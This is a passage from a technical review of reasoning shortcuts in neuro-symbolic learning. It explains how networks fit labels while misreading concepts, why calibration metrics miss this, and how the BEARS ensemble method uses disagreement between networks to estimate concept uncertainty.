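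They also found that an early lead can prevent a network from learning an answer that the data do determine. They gave a network the same input twice, once with A or B as acceptable answers and once with A or C. Only A fits both, but they arranged for B and C to start ahead of A. With the usual loss, the network failed to learn A in six of 30 trials when there were ten possible outputs, and in all ten trials when there were 100. With a different loss, designed to keep the ratios between the probabilities of acceptable answers constant, it learned A reliably.

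### A dispute about separate concept outputs

Most neuro-symbolic predictors have a separate output for each concept and multiply the probabilities, instead of using one softmax over whole concept vectors. In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) argue that this design avoids the problem. In their task, a pair of handwritten digits stood for a red and a green light, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The label recorded whether at most one light was on.

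They first trained a network with a softmax over the four combinations. Averaged over 20 runs, one output took most of the probability for all three permitted combinations, as the theorem by Zombori and colleagues would suggest. They then trained two separate detectors, one per light, which learned to read the digits correctly. When they left out the examples that broke the rule, the detectors reported both lights off for every image, so they concluded that earlier reports of a bias towards certainty came from training without such examples.

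Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, correctly reply that the traffic light task has no reasoning shortcut. The pairs that break the rule force both detectors to report "on" for a 1. A pair with only one light on obeys the rule, so the other detector must report "off" for a 0. This leaves only the correct reading, so the detectors were certain and right.

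One test used the parity of two bits, shown as handwritten digits and labelled "same" or "different". This task has a shortcut, because swapping 0 and 1 leaves every label correct. In all 20 runs the network learned the labels, but in 11 of them it learned to classify 0s as 1s and 1s as 0s, with high confidence.

Separate yes-or-no outputs can also amplify an early lead. The slope for a concept is then its probability among the consistent vectors minus its overall probability. Suppose an untrained network is given images of a 1 and a 0, labelled "different", and assigns the value 1 a probability of 0.4 for the first image and 0.6 for the second. The correct reading has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the swapped one 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so Z is 0.52. Among the consistent readings, the first digit is a 1 with probability 0.16/0.52 = 0.31, which is below 0.4. Training therefore lowers the 0.4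 and, by the same calculation, raises the 0.6. If the network had started with 0.6 and 0.4, training would have moved it towards the correct reading.

The objection by Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires therefore holds for tasks where the labels determine the concepts. In other tasks, both designs can become certain of a wrong concept. Van Krieken and colleagues argue that treating the concepts as independent is another cause of this certainty.

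### When the choice becomes final

In *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, Gao and Jiang (2026) studied when training settles on one set of concept values. In abductive learning, a program uses the rules to find concept values that would explain the known answers, and the network then trains on those values. In the version they analysed, each update adjusts the network's predictions to raise ln Z, where Z is now the probability that the predicted concepts satisfy every constraint in the whole training set.

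They prove that once Z exceeds 1/2, no predicted concept changes again, whether it is right or wrong. The proof assumes that any two complete sets of concept values that satisfy the constraints differ in at least two places. For a yes-or-no prediction to flip, its probability must pass through 1/2. At most one of its two values can satisfy the constraints for any given set of other values, so Z can't be more than 1/2 at that moment. Sufficiently small training steps never lower Z, so once Z is above 1/2 it stays there and no prediction can flip.

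The driving rule doesn't meet this assumption. A red light with a pedestrian and a red light without one both mean "stop", and they differ in only one concept. Once the extractor is certain that an image shows a red light, the image's label no longer affects the prediction for "pedestrian". Sums of digits are different, because changing one digit always changes the sum.

Gao and Jiang tested the result on small photographs of birds and cats. They divided 24 images into six groups of four and told the learner only how many cats each group contained, which left 9,216 ways to label the images. All 96 runs matched every count with high confidence, but 93 of them mislabelled at least one image. After each run passed the threshold, they continued it in three ways designed to disturb the labels, but none of the 288 continuations changed any label.

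The proof requires fixed image features and updates that each use all the data, but a related experiment trained whole networks in the usual way. It used 1,024 images in groups of four and two common training algorithms, SGD and Adam. In 28 cases, both algorithms started from the same network and matched all the counts. Their labels differed every time, on a median of 90 images. Which wrong concept a network learns can therefore depend on the training algorithm.

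Ruling out every shortcut doesn't guarantee that a network learns the correct labels either. In another experiment, counts from pairs of images determined every label. When pairs with one bird and one cat had a weight of 0.98 in the loss, 25 of 96 runs ended with the labels of all 256 images reversed. At a weight of 0.90, all 96 runs learned the correct labels. Unlike a reasoning shortcut, this failure is visible in the answers, because the reversed labels give the wrong count for every pair of two birds or two cats.

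### Certain misreadings of handwritten digits

The most direct measurements of misplaced certainty come from the 2024 paper by Marconato and colleagues. They trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks in their usual form, without concept labels, and averaged the results over five runs. The test data included the true concepts, so they could measure accuracy and calibration for concepts as well as labels.

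The main dataset, MNIST-Half, uses handwritten digits from 0 to 4. One network reads both digits in a pair, and the label is their sum. The training set contains only four kinds of pair, in either order: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

As before, write α(2) for the value that the network gives to images of a 2. The first sum forces α(0) = 0, and the second then forces α(1) = 1. The other two require α(2) + α(3) = 5 and α(2) + α(4) = 6. If α(2) were 0 or 1, α(4) would have to be 6 or 5, which are not available values. That leaves three possibilities for α(2), each of which determines the rest:

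| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Shortcut A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut B | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

According to the paper's main text, the data determine only the digit 0, but the enumeration matches the paper's appendix, which lists both 0 and 1. Each shortcut misreads every 2, 3 and 4.

The researchers tested the models on new images of the kinds of pair seen in training and on pairs that never occurred in it. In *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Song and Hoehndorf (2026) use the same dataset and count 18 of the 25 ordered pairs as unseen.

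| System | Pairs | Label accuracy | Label ECE | Concept accuracy | Concept ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | seen | 98% | 0.02 | 43% | 0.69 |
| Semantic loss | seen | 99% | 0.01 | 43% | 0.71 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | seen | 98% | 0.02 | 42% | 0.70 |
| DeepProbLog | unseen | 6% | 0.92 | 39% | 0.87 |
| Semantic loss | unseen | 1% | 0.95 | 39% | 0.88 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | unseen | 6% | 0.94 | 39% | 0.87 |

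The accuracies almost exactly match those the two shortcuts would produce. In the seven ordered pairs from training, six of the 14 digits (43%) are a 0 or a 1. In the 18 unseen pairs, 14 of the 36 digits (39%) are a 0 or a 1. Both shortcuts give the right sum for only one of the 18 unseen pairs (6%), which is 1 + 1. For 2 + 2, for example, shortcut A gives 3 + 3 = 6 and shortcut B gives 4 + 4 = 8. The results varied so little between runs that probably every run learned one of the two shortcuts. The semantic loss did even worse on unseen sums, probably because it computes the label with a separate small network, which was never trained on 1 + 1.

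Concept accuracy hardly changed between seen and unseen pairs. The network had misread the digits from the start, but its errors no longer cancelled out on the new pairs.

The concept ECE values of around 0.70 are puzzling. A network that is completely certain of every digit and reads 43% of them correctly should have an ECE of 0.57. For the ECE to be higher, the network would have to be unsure of digits it reads correctly, which is hard to reconcile with its confident, correct answers for 0 + 0. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but severe overconfidence is still the most plausible interpretation.

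The researchers also used MNIST-EvenOdd, whose training pairs leave all ten digits ambiguous. With the semantic loss, the network got 97% of the labels right with a label ECE of 0.02, but only 1% of the digits, with a concept ECE of 0.82. DeepProbLog also got 1% of the digits right, but it reached only 71% on labels, so it hadn't fully learned the task. Logic Tensor Networks got 70% of the labels and 28% of the digits right. Andolfi and Giunchiglia later measured 13% concept accuracy for Logic Tensor Networks on this dataset, so the figure depends on the set-up, but both results are low.

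### Why label confidence and temperature scaling do not help

On the seen pairs of MNIST-Half, the label probabilities are nearly perfect and don't reveal the problem. A network that gave equal probability to the correct reading and both shortcuts would have the same label confidence as one certain of shortcut A.

Label confidence doesn't reveal the errors on the unseen pairs either. DeepProbLog had an accuracy of 6%, an ECE of 0.92, and an average confidence of about 98% in its sums. It was certain of each digit, so applying the rule made it certain of the sum.

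Temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a number T, corrects overconfident image classifiers well. But fitting T here also requires concept labels, which Bortolotti and colleagues describe as typically unavailable.

Choosing T on the labels instead would make the problem worse. In the last row of the table for the pedestrian image, "red light only" has a probability of 0.883 and Z is 0.999. With T = 2, "red light only" falls to 0.657, which is an improvement, but "neither" rises from 0.001 to 0.022, so Z falls to 0.978 and the label loss grows from 0.001 to 0.022. A T below 1 makes "red light only" more probable and brings Z even closer to 1. When the most probable concept vector always gives the correct label, the label loss is lowest when T is as small as possible, which makes the network completely certain of its wrong concept.

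Temperature scaling can correct the network's average confidence, but it can't identify which concepts are wrong. Suppose someone does annotate some digits in MNIST-Half, and the network is equally confident about all five. The best single T would lower its confidence to about 0.43 for every digit, since 43% of its predictions are correct. The concept ECE would then be close to zero, but the network would have the same confidence for a 0, which it always classifies correctly, as for a 2, which it always misclassifies.

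### Driving scenes and coloured shapes

The BDD-OIA dataset tests whether the same thing happens with real images. It has about 16,000 dashcam frames for training and 4,500 for testing. Each frame is labeled with which actions are safe among driving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Annotators also marked 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as an obstacle in the left lane, a red light or a person, and hand-written rules connect these concepts to the actions. An object detector trained on other images first turns each frame into 2,048 numbers, from which the model predicts the concepts.

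Marconato and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog here, because it is the only one of their three systems that guarantees its predictions obey the safety rules. Trained without concept labels, it had an F1 score of 0.72 on actions and 0.34 on concepts. Its average ECE was 0.08 for actions and 0.84 for concepts. When the researchers grouped the concepts by action, the concept ECE was somewhat lower, ranging from 0.59 for left turns to 0.79 for right turns, and the left-turn value varied widely between runs.

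These results are harder to interpret than those for digits. An action score of 0.72 means the model often predicted the wrong actions too, so ordinary recognition errors probably account for some of the bad concepts. Nobody can list the shortcuts by hand and check them against the model's mistakes, as one can for MNIST-Half. Still, the calibration of the actions was little indication of how badly calibrated the concepts were.

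The same paper shows that this overconfidence can make a model's uncertainty a poor guide to which concepts annotators should label first. The researchers used Kandinsky, a task in which a model must decide whether three pictures of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. They gave DeepProbLog the correct shape and colour for ten red squares, then repeatedly annotated the ten objects with the highest concept entropy. This worked no better than annotating ten objects at random. With either method, concept accuracy levelled off at around 75%.

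## What useful uncertainty about concepts would look like

When the labels don't settle what "pedestrian" means, a model could at least have low confidence in "pedestrian" and high confidence in the concepts that the labels do settle. This would help users decide which outputs to distrust and annotators decide which images to label first. Marconato and colleagues (2024) call this property shortcut awareness and propose it as a goal for tasks where removing the shortcuts is too expensive. They set three requirements. The model must be accurate and confident about concepts that no shortcut affects, and have low confidence in the others. Its label predictions must stay accurate. It must also achieve this without costly concept labels, since anyone who had those could train the concepts directly.

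Without the requirement on labels, a model can pass by learning nothing. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) gives an example in which the task was to tell from two handwritten digits whether exactly one of them was odd. Swapping "odd" and "even" leaves every label correct, so a suitably uncertain model should give each digit a probability of 0.5 of being odd. One model did so and got 97% of the labels right. Another had collapsed to 0.5 for every digit and got 50% right, no better than guessing. Yet both had the highest possible concept entropy, and their concept ECEs were similar, at 0.013 for the first model and 0.016 for the collapsed one.

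### Every well-fitting model is a mixture of remappings

To be uncertain about concepts without losing label accuracy, a model has to spread its probability over concept vectors that give the right label. It can do this by mixing concept remappings that each fit the labels. Marconato and colleagues prove that this is the only way, provided that each image determines its concepts and each concept vector has one label.

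The reason is short. Let p(c | g) be the probability that the extractor reports vector c, averaged over all images whose true vector is g. For every g, draw one reported vector at random with these probabilities. A full set of draws is a remapping α, and its probability is

ω(α) = Π p(α(g) | g), over all true vectors g

Mixing the remappings with these weights recovers the original p(c | g). If the model fits the labels perfectly, it assigns zero probability to any concept vector with the wrong label, so every remapping with a positive weight also fits the labels. If a concept vector can have several labels, some perfectly fitting models are not mixtures of this kind, and in some tasks none are.

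The remaining choice is the weights. The 2024 paper proposes to choose, among all models that fit the labels, the one with the highest concept entropy:

maximize H = −Σ p(g) Σ p(c | g) log₂ p(c | g)

where the outer sum runs over true vectors and the inner one over reported vectors. If all fitting remappings report the same vector for g, then g contributes nothing to this sum, whatever the weights. If they report k different vectors, its entropy can reach log₂ k bits. In MNIST-Half, where three readings of the digits fit the sums, a 0 and a 1 have an entropy of zero under any weights. The digits 2, 3 and 4 have three possible values each, so they can reach 1.58 bits. The entropy therefore rises only where the labels leave room for it.

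A model can't always be maximally uncertain about every concept at once, as Marconato and colleagues note. Suppose one classifier reads a 1 and a 2, and the label is the larger digit. Five readings fit the label: (0, 2), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 0). To be as uncertain as possible about the 1, the model must give each of its three candidate values a probability of one third. The readings (0, 2) and (1, 2) then have two thirds of the probability between them. Both read the 2 correctly, so the model must give the correct value for the 2 a probability of at least two thirds, and can't spread probability equally over its three candidates.

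Requiring high entropy is stricter than some definitions of awareness. Van Krieken and colleagues call a model weakly aware if it can represent at least one mixture that gives every remapping a weight above zero, and completely aware if it can represent all mixtures. These definitions concern what a model can represent, and it may still learn something else in training. A mixture with a weight of 0.998 on one shortcut and 0.001 on each of two alternatives would also satisfy the weaker definition, but a user would see almost complete certainty.

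### Two driving models that merge concepts in opposite directions

The 2024 paper illustrates the proposal with two driving models. Both always choose correctly between "stop" and "go", and both are certain of their concepts. However, one labels both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", while the other labels them both as "pedestrian".

| In the image | First model | Second model | Average of the two |
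|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | red light | pedestrian | 0.5 red light, 0.5 pedestrian |
| Red light | red light | pedestrian | 0.5 red light, 0.5 pedestrian |
| Green light only | green light | green light | 1.0 green light |

The average still gives "stop" a probability of 1 in the first two rows, because both halves of it mean "stop". It has 1 bit of entropy about pedestrians and red lights and none about green lights. Nobody had to annotate a pedestrian to get this result. (The averaging has to be done on whole concept vectors. Two separate detectors that each output 0.5 would give "neither" a probability of 0.25, and the probability of "stop" would fall to 0.75.)

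Neither of the two models is right, but their average gives exactly the same probabilities in all three rows as an equal mix of the correct model and one that swaps the two names. Because different mixtures can produce the same average, the average can only show that the labels allow both meanings, not whether any of the models in it is right.

### What agreement between models can establish

Agreement between mappings can show that a concept's value is correct, just as disagreement warns that it may be wrong. Takemura and colleagues collect all mappings that satisfy the rules and define the disagreement set as the outputs on which at least two of them differ. The correct mapping is assumed to be in this collection, so every output outside the disagreement set has its correct value. In MNIST-Half, the disagreement set is {2, 3, 4}, and all three readings are right about 0 and 1.

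The logic is sound, but it has four premises, and each can fail in practice.

The rules and labels must be correct. Suppose someone labels pairs of 3s with the sum 8 instead of 6. Every network that fits these labels reads a 3 as a 4. If the training set also has a 3 and a 2 labelled 5, every network reads the 2 as a 1, so the networks all agree on the wrong value for both digits. The program by Takemura and colleagues raises an error if the intended mapping breaks one of the rules, but someone has to write down that mapping and apply it to the actual training labels.

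Each image must also contain enough information to determine its concepts. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that this condition fails for a self-driving car when something blocks part of the view. Several good models may then agree on a probability of 0.3 for "pedestrian". Their agreement shows that adding more models won't help, but it doesn't show whether a pedestrian is there.

The networks must be able to represent the correct mapping. Suppose an engineer expects only small digits and gives the classifier the outputs 0 to 3, but the training set has pairs of a 5 and a 1 labelled 6. The label fits only if both digits are read as 3, so again all the networks agree, fit every label and are wrong. The same problem can arise less artificially when all the networks receive their input from the same pretrained object detector, as in the BDD-OIA experiments. If the detector misses small,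 distant pedestrians, no network can recover them, and all the networks may learn to attribute stops for those pedestrians to the same wrong concept.

Finally, the comparison must cover the alternative mappings. The argument concerns all mappings that fit, but in practice people compare a handful of trained networks. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues suggest this comparison as a check when concept annotations are missing. If networks that fit the labels perfectly disagree on their concepts, there must be shortcuts, but they warn that agreement doesn't rule shortcuts out, because the networks may share one.

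The two driving models show how easily this happens. They agree about green lights, and the 2024 paper treats "green light" as a concept the model can safely be confident about. But the stop rule never uses green lights, so a model that never reports one would fit the labels just as well. Under the survey's stricter rule, "go" also requires a green light. Even then, a detector that always reports one fits every label, because every "go" image has a green light and no "stop" label depends on one. The average is certain about green lights only because it includes no model that gets them wrong.

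Covering the alternatives only requires that at least one model contradict each wrong concept, so we don't need to find them all. In MNIST-Half, the two shortcuts alone expose all three ambiguous digits because they give different values to each. Still, the number of candidates can be enormous. Marconato and colleagues put the number of fitting remappings for BDD-OIA at 7²¹ × 57¹¹⁴ × 280²⁸⁰, which has about 900 digits. For smaller tasks, a program can search for alternatives exhaustively, but Takemura and colleagues show that counting them is #P-complete, and so at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

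### How shared training bias produces unanimous errors

Training several networks from different random starting points can miss alternatives, because the networks usually have the same architecture, data and loss, and all of these can favour one shortcut. The method would work well if each run produced a random remapping from those that fit.

Suppose that 90% of training runs end in the same shortcut. Someone who trained five networks independently would then have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing them all agree on the same wrong concepts. With ten networks, the chance would be 35%. If runs were equally likely to end in either of two remappings, five of them would all end in the wrong one only about 3% of the time.

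The experiments on MNIST-Half suggest that strong biases of this kind occur in practice. When Marconato and colleagues averaged five Logic Tensor Networks trained as an ordinary ensemble, the concept ECE fell only from 0.70 to 0.69. Most likely nearly all of the networks had learned the same shortcut, because if they had split between the two, their average would have been much less confident about the digits 2, 3 and 4.

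Images unlike those in the training set make the problem worse. A sufficiently flexible network can fit all the training labels and still output anything on a kind of image it wasn't trained on, so the full set of networks that fit the labels never agrees about such images. If five trained networks do agree about one, their agreement comes from other things they share, such as their architecture, and not from the labels. These shared properties may well lead to the right answer, as they often do in ordinary image recognition, but the agreement argument gives no reason to expect it.

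### Uncertainty about one image and uncertainty about a meaning

We can measure how much labels leave undetermined about concepts by counting either the concept vectors that would explain a single image's label or the mappings that would explain all the labels in the training set. The two methods can give very different answers.

Suppose a training set has two kinds of pair, two 3s labelled 6 and a 3 and a 2 labelled 5, and the same classifier reads each digit separately. The first label forces α(3) = 3, and the second then forces α(2) = 2. Only this mapping fits both labels, so there is no reason to be uncertain about it. But the label 5 by itself allows six pairs of values, from 0 and 5 to 5 and 0. A model that spread its probability evenly over those six would give the correct pair a probability of only 1/6 and have 2.58 bits of entropy, even though the training data determine both digits.

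The same comparison for MNIST-Half, where the values run from 0 to 4, shows that the two counts sometimes coincide:

| Digits in the image | Label | Pairs of values that explain the label | Pairs that some fitting mapping produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

If a pair of images shows a 0 and a 1, the label alone is also consistent with reading them as a 1 and a 0. Pairs of two 0s rule out this reading, but only if the model connects what it learns from one image with what it learns from another.

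*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* traces reasoning shortcuts to the set of concept vectors that explain a single label. A shortcut requires this set to contain more than one vector, but the pairs of 3s and 2s show that this isn't enough. Some methods train a network to give every vector in the set equal probability. Van Krieken and colleagues do this for the parity of two bits. It gives the right result there because the correct reading and the swapped one produce exactly the two vectors that explain each label. On a task like the one with 3s and 2s, the same target would make the network uncertain where it shouldn't be.

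The counts are also equal when the extractor processes the whole image at once and can represent any function. It can then map each true vector to any vector with the same label, regardless of how it maps the others. So the two kinds of uncertainty differ only when how the extractor maps one image constrains how it maps others, as when it uses a single classifier for all digits.

Uncertainty about a concept and uncertainty from blurred images also respond differently to annotation. Under an even mixture of the three readings, each of a thousand images of a 2 in MNIST-Half has 1.58 bits of entropy, all from not knowing which reading is correct. Annotating one 2 decides between the readings and settles every 2, 3 and 4 in the dataset. If the uncertainty came from a thousand blurred images, annotating one would settle only that one. Entropy computed image by image doesn't distinguish between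 these two cases. Takemura and colleagues prove that in favourable cases the number of annotations needed to identify the correct mapping grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, though in the worst case someone must annotate every output in the disagreement set.

### Calibration is not enough

The first requirement for shortcut awareness is that confidence should differ between good and bad concepts, a property researchers call discrimination. However, the requirement is named calibration, and most experiments measure it by concept ECE. Calibration and discrimination are different properties, and a model can have either without the other.

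Suppose two models each get half of their concept predictions wrong. The first has a confidence of 0.5 in every prediction. Like the pedestrian detector that outputs 0.1 for every image, it has an ECE of zero and gives no hint of which predictions to distrust. The second has a confidence of 0.9 in every correct prediction and 0.6 in every wrong one. For the second model,

ECE = ½ × |1 − 0.9| + ½ × |0 − 0.6| = 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35

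By this measure the second model is far worse, but ignoring its predictions with confidence below 0.75 avoids every error. We can measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The second model scores 1 and the first scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

The second model's fault is also easier to fix. A few annotated images would show that the model is right when it outputs 0.9 and wrong when it outputs 0.6, and a simple table could then correct the numbers. A table can't help the first model, because its outputs are all the same.

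Another weakness of ECE matters for ambiguous concepts: it depends on which value the model gives the highest probability, and in a near tie a tiny difference decides that for every image at once. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf trained 20 ordinary networks on their odd-and-even task, and 55% of them learned the swapped meaning. They averaged the networks in two groups of ten. One group happened to be evenly split, and its concept ECE was 0.005. The other must have had six networks with the swapped meaning. Its average gave the wrong value a probability of only about 0.6, which is close to complete uncertainty. But the wrong value was ahead on nearly every digit, so accuracy was close to zero and the ECE was 0.589.

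On MNIST-Half, a model that gets every digit right can even have twice the calibration error of one that gets most of them wrong. A model with ideal uncertainty is certain of every 0 and 1, and gives each of the three candidate values for a 2, 3 or 4 a probability of one third. In the pairs seen in training, eight of the 14 digits are ambiguous. If one of the shortcuts has a tiny lead in probability, the model gets all eight wrong at a confidence of one third, and the ECE is 8/14 × 1/3 = 0.19. If the correct reading has the lead, the model gets all eight right, and the ECE is 8/14 × 2/3 = 0.38.

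One remedy is to score ties by their expected result, so that a three-way tie that includes the right value counts as one third correct. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf do this in another experiment, where the labels merge some of the digits from 0 to 5. This scoring is fair to deliberate ties, but it also rewards too much uncertainty. When they forced a model to treat 0, 1 and 2 as interchangeable, although the labels set 0 apart, the ECE on the digits that were ambiguous was 0.009, slightly better than the 0.013 of a model with the right ties. The mistake did show in label accuracy, which dropped from 99.6% to 83.5%.

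### Concepts that are right by luck

In the parity experiment by van Krieken and colleagues, nine networks learned the right digits and 11 swapped 0 and 1. The networks differed only in their random start, which raises the question of whether a network that happens to be right should have low confidence.

Under the first requirement, the model should have low confidence in this concept because a shortcut affects it. The formal definition in the 2024 paper makes this explicit, though its wording is misleading. It counts a concept vector as "mispredicted" whenever two fitting remappings differ on it, even if the model gets it right. Low confidence therefore indicates ambiguity, and some of the concepts marked this way will be correct.

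The drawback is that someone with a lucky network will distrust good concepts and may pay for annotations that change nothing. Avoiding this would require giving the nine lucky networks high confidence and the 11 unlucky ones low confidence, but telling the two groups apart takes information that isn't in the labels, such as one annotated digit.

Uncertainty about concepts also changes what calibration can mean. Within one network, the digits are either all right or all wrong, so a confidence of 0.5 never matches the share of correct predictions. It does match across many training runs, about half of which turn out right. A confidence of 0.5 in "pedestrian" then means that about half of the networks trained this way learn the right meaning, not that this particular car recognizes half of the pedestrians it meets.

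### Whether all remappings deserve equal weight

Maximizing entropy favours spreading probability evenly over the remappings that fit the labels. The usual justification is that the labels give no reason to prefer one of these remappings to another. In Bayesian terms, a remapping's probability after training is proportional to its probability before training times the probability it gives to the labels. All fitting remappings give the labels the same probability, so training doesn't change their relative probabilities. An even spread is therefore an assumption about the probabilities before training, and the data can't confirm it.

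For some tasks there is a good argument for that assumption. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf point out that if swapping two names changes nothing in the task, it should not change the model's uncertainty either. A probability of 0.7 for one reading would become 0.3 after the swap, and only 0.5 stays the same. But this argument requires reversible relabelings. Both shortcuts in MNIST-Half give two digits the same value, so neither can be reversed and the argument doesn't apply. It also doesn't fully apply when the data contain even weak evidence for one reading. They acknowledge that the right probabilities are then close to equal but not equal, and that their method can't represent the difference.

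"Equal" is ambiguous too. In the example with the larger of two digits, if each of the five fitting readings gets probability 1/5, the 1 is read as a 2 with probability 0.6, because three of those readings assign it that value. We could instead give each of the three candidate values probability 1/3, and no principle mentioned so far determines which to use.

In the driving task, if the extractor can represent any function, weighting all 186,624 fitting remappings equally gives the same probability to every concept vector that means "stop". Leaving green lights aside, those vectors are a pedestrian, a red light, or both. Two of the three include a pedestrian, so the model assigns a probability of 0.67 to a pedestrian in every image where the car should stop. If only one in ten of those images shows a pedestrian, that probability is far too high, even though the model has the highest possible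 entropy. Ordinary traffic statistics would give a better estimate without any annotated images.

Some remappings also seem less plausible than others. A remapping that swaps pedestrians and red lights only when a green light is visible is more complicated than one that always gets them right, and many people would give it less weight. How much less is a matter of judgement. How often training finds a remapping can't replace that judgement, because nearly all DeepProbLog runs on digit addition ended in a shortcut.

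How much this matters depends on how the uncertainty estimates are used. Rough weights are enough to find out which concepts to distrust, because any mixture with substantial weight on conflicting remappings raises the entropy of the same concepts. But a self-driving car that weighs the probability of a pedestrian against the drawbacks of braking needs an accurate probability, which requires information that the labels don't contain.

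## Using disagreement between several networks

Averaging several networks does little to reduce overconfidence if most of them learn the same shortcut. In the 2024 paper, Marconato and colleagues therefore train networks one after another, pushing each new one away from the concepts the earlier ones learned. Their method, BEARS ("be aware of reasoning shortcuts"), needs only images, labels and rules, like an ordinary neuro-symbolic predictor.

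### Training each network to differ from the others

The first network trains on the labels alone and then stays fixed. Each later network, number t in the sequence, trains to maximize the average over all training images of

log p_t(label | image) + γ₁ × KL(p_t ‖ p̄) + γ₂ × H(p_t)

Here p_t is the new network's distribution over concept vectors, and p̄ is the average distribution of all t networks, including the new one. The engineer chooses the weights γ₁ and γ₂. Once all the networks are trained, BEARS averages their concept distributions with equal weight.

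The label term, log p_t(label | image), is the same as in ordinary training. The diversity term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) log₂ (p(c) / q(c))

which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose the first driving network is certain that an image of a pedestrian shows only a red light. If the second network is certain of the same thing, the average equals its own distribution and the divergence is zero. If it is certain of a pedestrian instead, the average gives that reading a probability of 1/2, and the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Certainty that the road is empty would also give 1 bit, but the rule would then output "go" and the label term would fall to minus infinity.

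The divergence can't exceed log₂ t, because the new network's own distribution makes up a share 1/t of the average. The implementation divides it by this maximum. The entropy term, H(p_t), rises when the new network is unsure of its own concepts, and the implementation scales it to a maximum of 1 as well. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds both terms to a loss that training minimizes, which would have the opposite effect. The formulas in the paper have the right signs.)

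The two shortcuts in MNIST-Half show how the diversity term leads to new readings. Suppose one network learned shortcut A and reads every 2 as a 3, and another learned shortcut B and reads every 2 as a 4. If a third network repeats shortcut A, the average gives "3" a probability of 2/3, so the third network's divergence from the average is log₂ 1.5 = 0.58 bits. If it reads the 2 correctly, its divergence is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. On images of a 0, all three networks agree, and any other reading would make the sum wrong.

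The weight γ₁ determines whether training ever accepts a worse fit to the labels in exchange for more disagreement. Suppose the first network is certain of the only reading that fits a label, such as two 0s for the sum 0, and the second moves a small probability ε to something else. Its label term falls by about ε, while the scaled diversity term rises by about 0.28ε, so the move improves the overall objective only if γ₁ is above roughly 3.6. Marconato and colleagues found that small weights let the networks converge on one shortcut, while large ones produced networks that differed but could fit the labels less well. They chose γ₁ by label loss and the ensemble's diversity, neither of which requires concept labels. On the digit tasks, the best value ranged from 0.1 for Logic Tensor Networks to 5 for the semantic loss.

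The objective follows from the goal of making concept entropy as high as the labels allow. For an average of M distributions with equal weights,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ KL(p_m ‖ p̄) + (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

The entropy of the average is −(1/M) Σ Σ p_m(c) log₂ p̄(c), where the sums run over networks and concept vectors. Splitting log₂ p̄(c) into log₂ p_m(c) minus log₂ (p_m(c)/p̄(c)) divides this total uncertainty over concept vectors into two parts. The networks' average entropy is the aleatoric part, and their average divergence from p̄ is the epistemic part, which measures their disagreement. BEARS increases the total step by step, since training each new network changes only that network.

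BEARS averages whole concept vectors, so it can represent an even split between "only a pedestrian" and "only a red light". Van Krieken and colleagues prove that a single network with independent concept outputs cannot represent some mixtures of this kind, which is one reason to use several networks.

### How many networks the guarantee requires

Marconato and colleagues prove that an ensemble of networks that fit the labels perfectly can reach the highest possible concept entropy, provided that each image determines its concepts and each concept vector has one label. The ensemble needs at most one network for each concept remapping that fits the labels. There are three such remappings for MNIST-Half and 49 for MNIST-EvenOdd. For BDD-OIA the number has about 900 digits, so nobody could train a network for each one.

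This upper limit is often far higher than necessary. In the simple driving task with three concepts, 186,624 remappings fit the labels, but six networks are enough. The six concept vectors that mean "stop" can be arranged in a circle, with each network shifting all of them by a different number of places, from zero to five. Three of the networks also swap the two vectors that mean "go". All six networks always give the right label. Across the ensemble, each "stop" vector is mapped to each of the six exactly once, and each "go" vector to each of the two equally often, so the average has the highest possible entropy.

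Marconato and colleagues used five networks for the digits and the coloured shapes and 20 for BDD-OIA. They note that even two networks help if they strongly disagree. However, the proof concerns the best ensemble that could exist, while BEARS trains one network at a time and may never find an important alternative.

### Why variations on one network miss the alternatives

Some methods use less computation by estimating uncertainty from a single trained network. Monte Carlo dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons when the network makes a prediction, repeats this many times and averages the results. The Laplace approximation puts a normal distribution around the trained weights and averages the predictions made with weights drawn from it. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the label loss, and narrow where the loss rises steeply. Marconato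 and colleagues used 30 samples for each method and applied the Laplace approximation only to the layer that outputs the concepts.

Both methods examine networks close to one that has already learned a particular reading of the concepts. Other readings may fit the labels just as well, but networks that fit badly can lie in between. Suppose images of a 2 and a 3 are labelled with their sum, 5, and a network outputs separate probabilities for the two digits. Shortcut A reads the 2 as a 3 and the 3 as a 2, while shortcut B reads them as 4 and 1. To change gradually from A to B, the network must lower its probability of reading the 2 as a 3 from 1 to 0. When that probability reaches 1/2, no value for the first digit has a probability above 1/2. Each value of the first digit gives the sum 5 with only one value of the second, so the label's probability is also at most 1/2. The label loss is then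 at least ln 2, or about 0.69, compared with almost zero for A or B.

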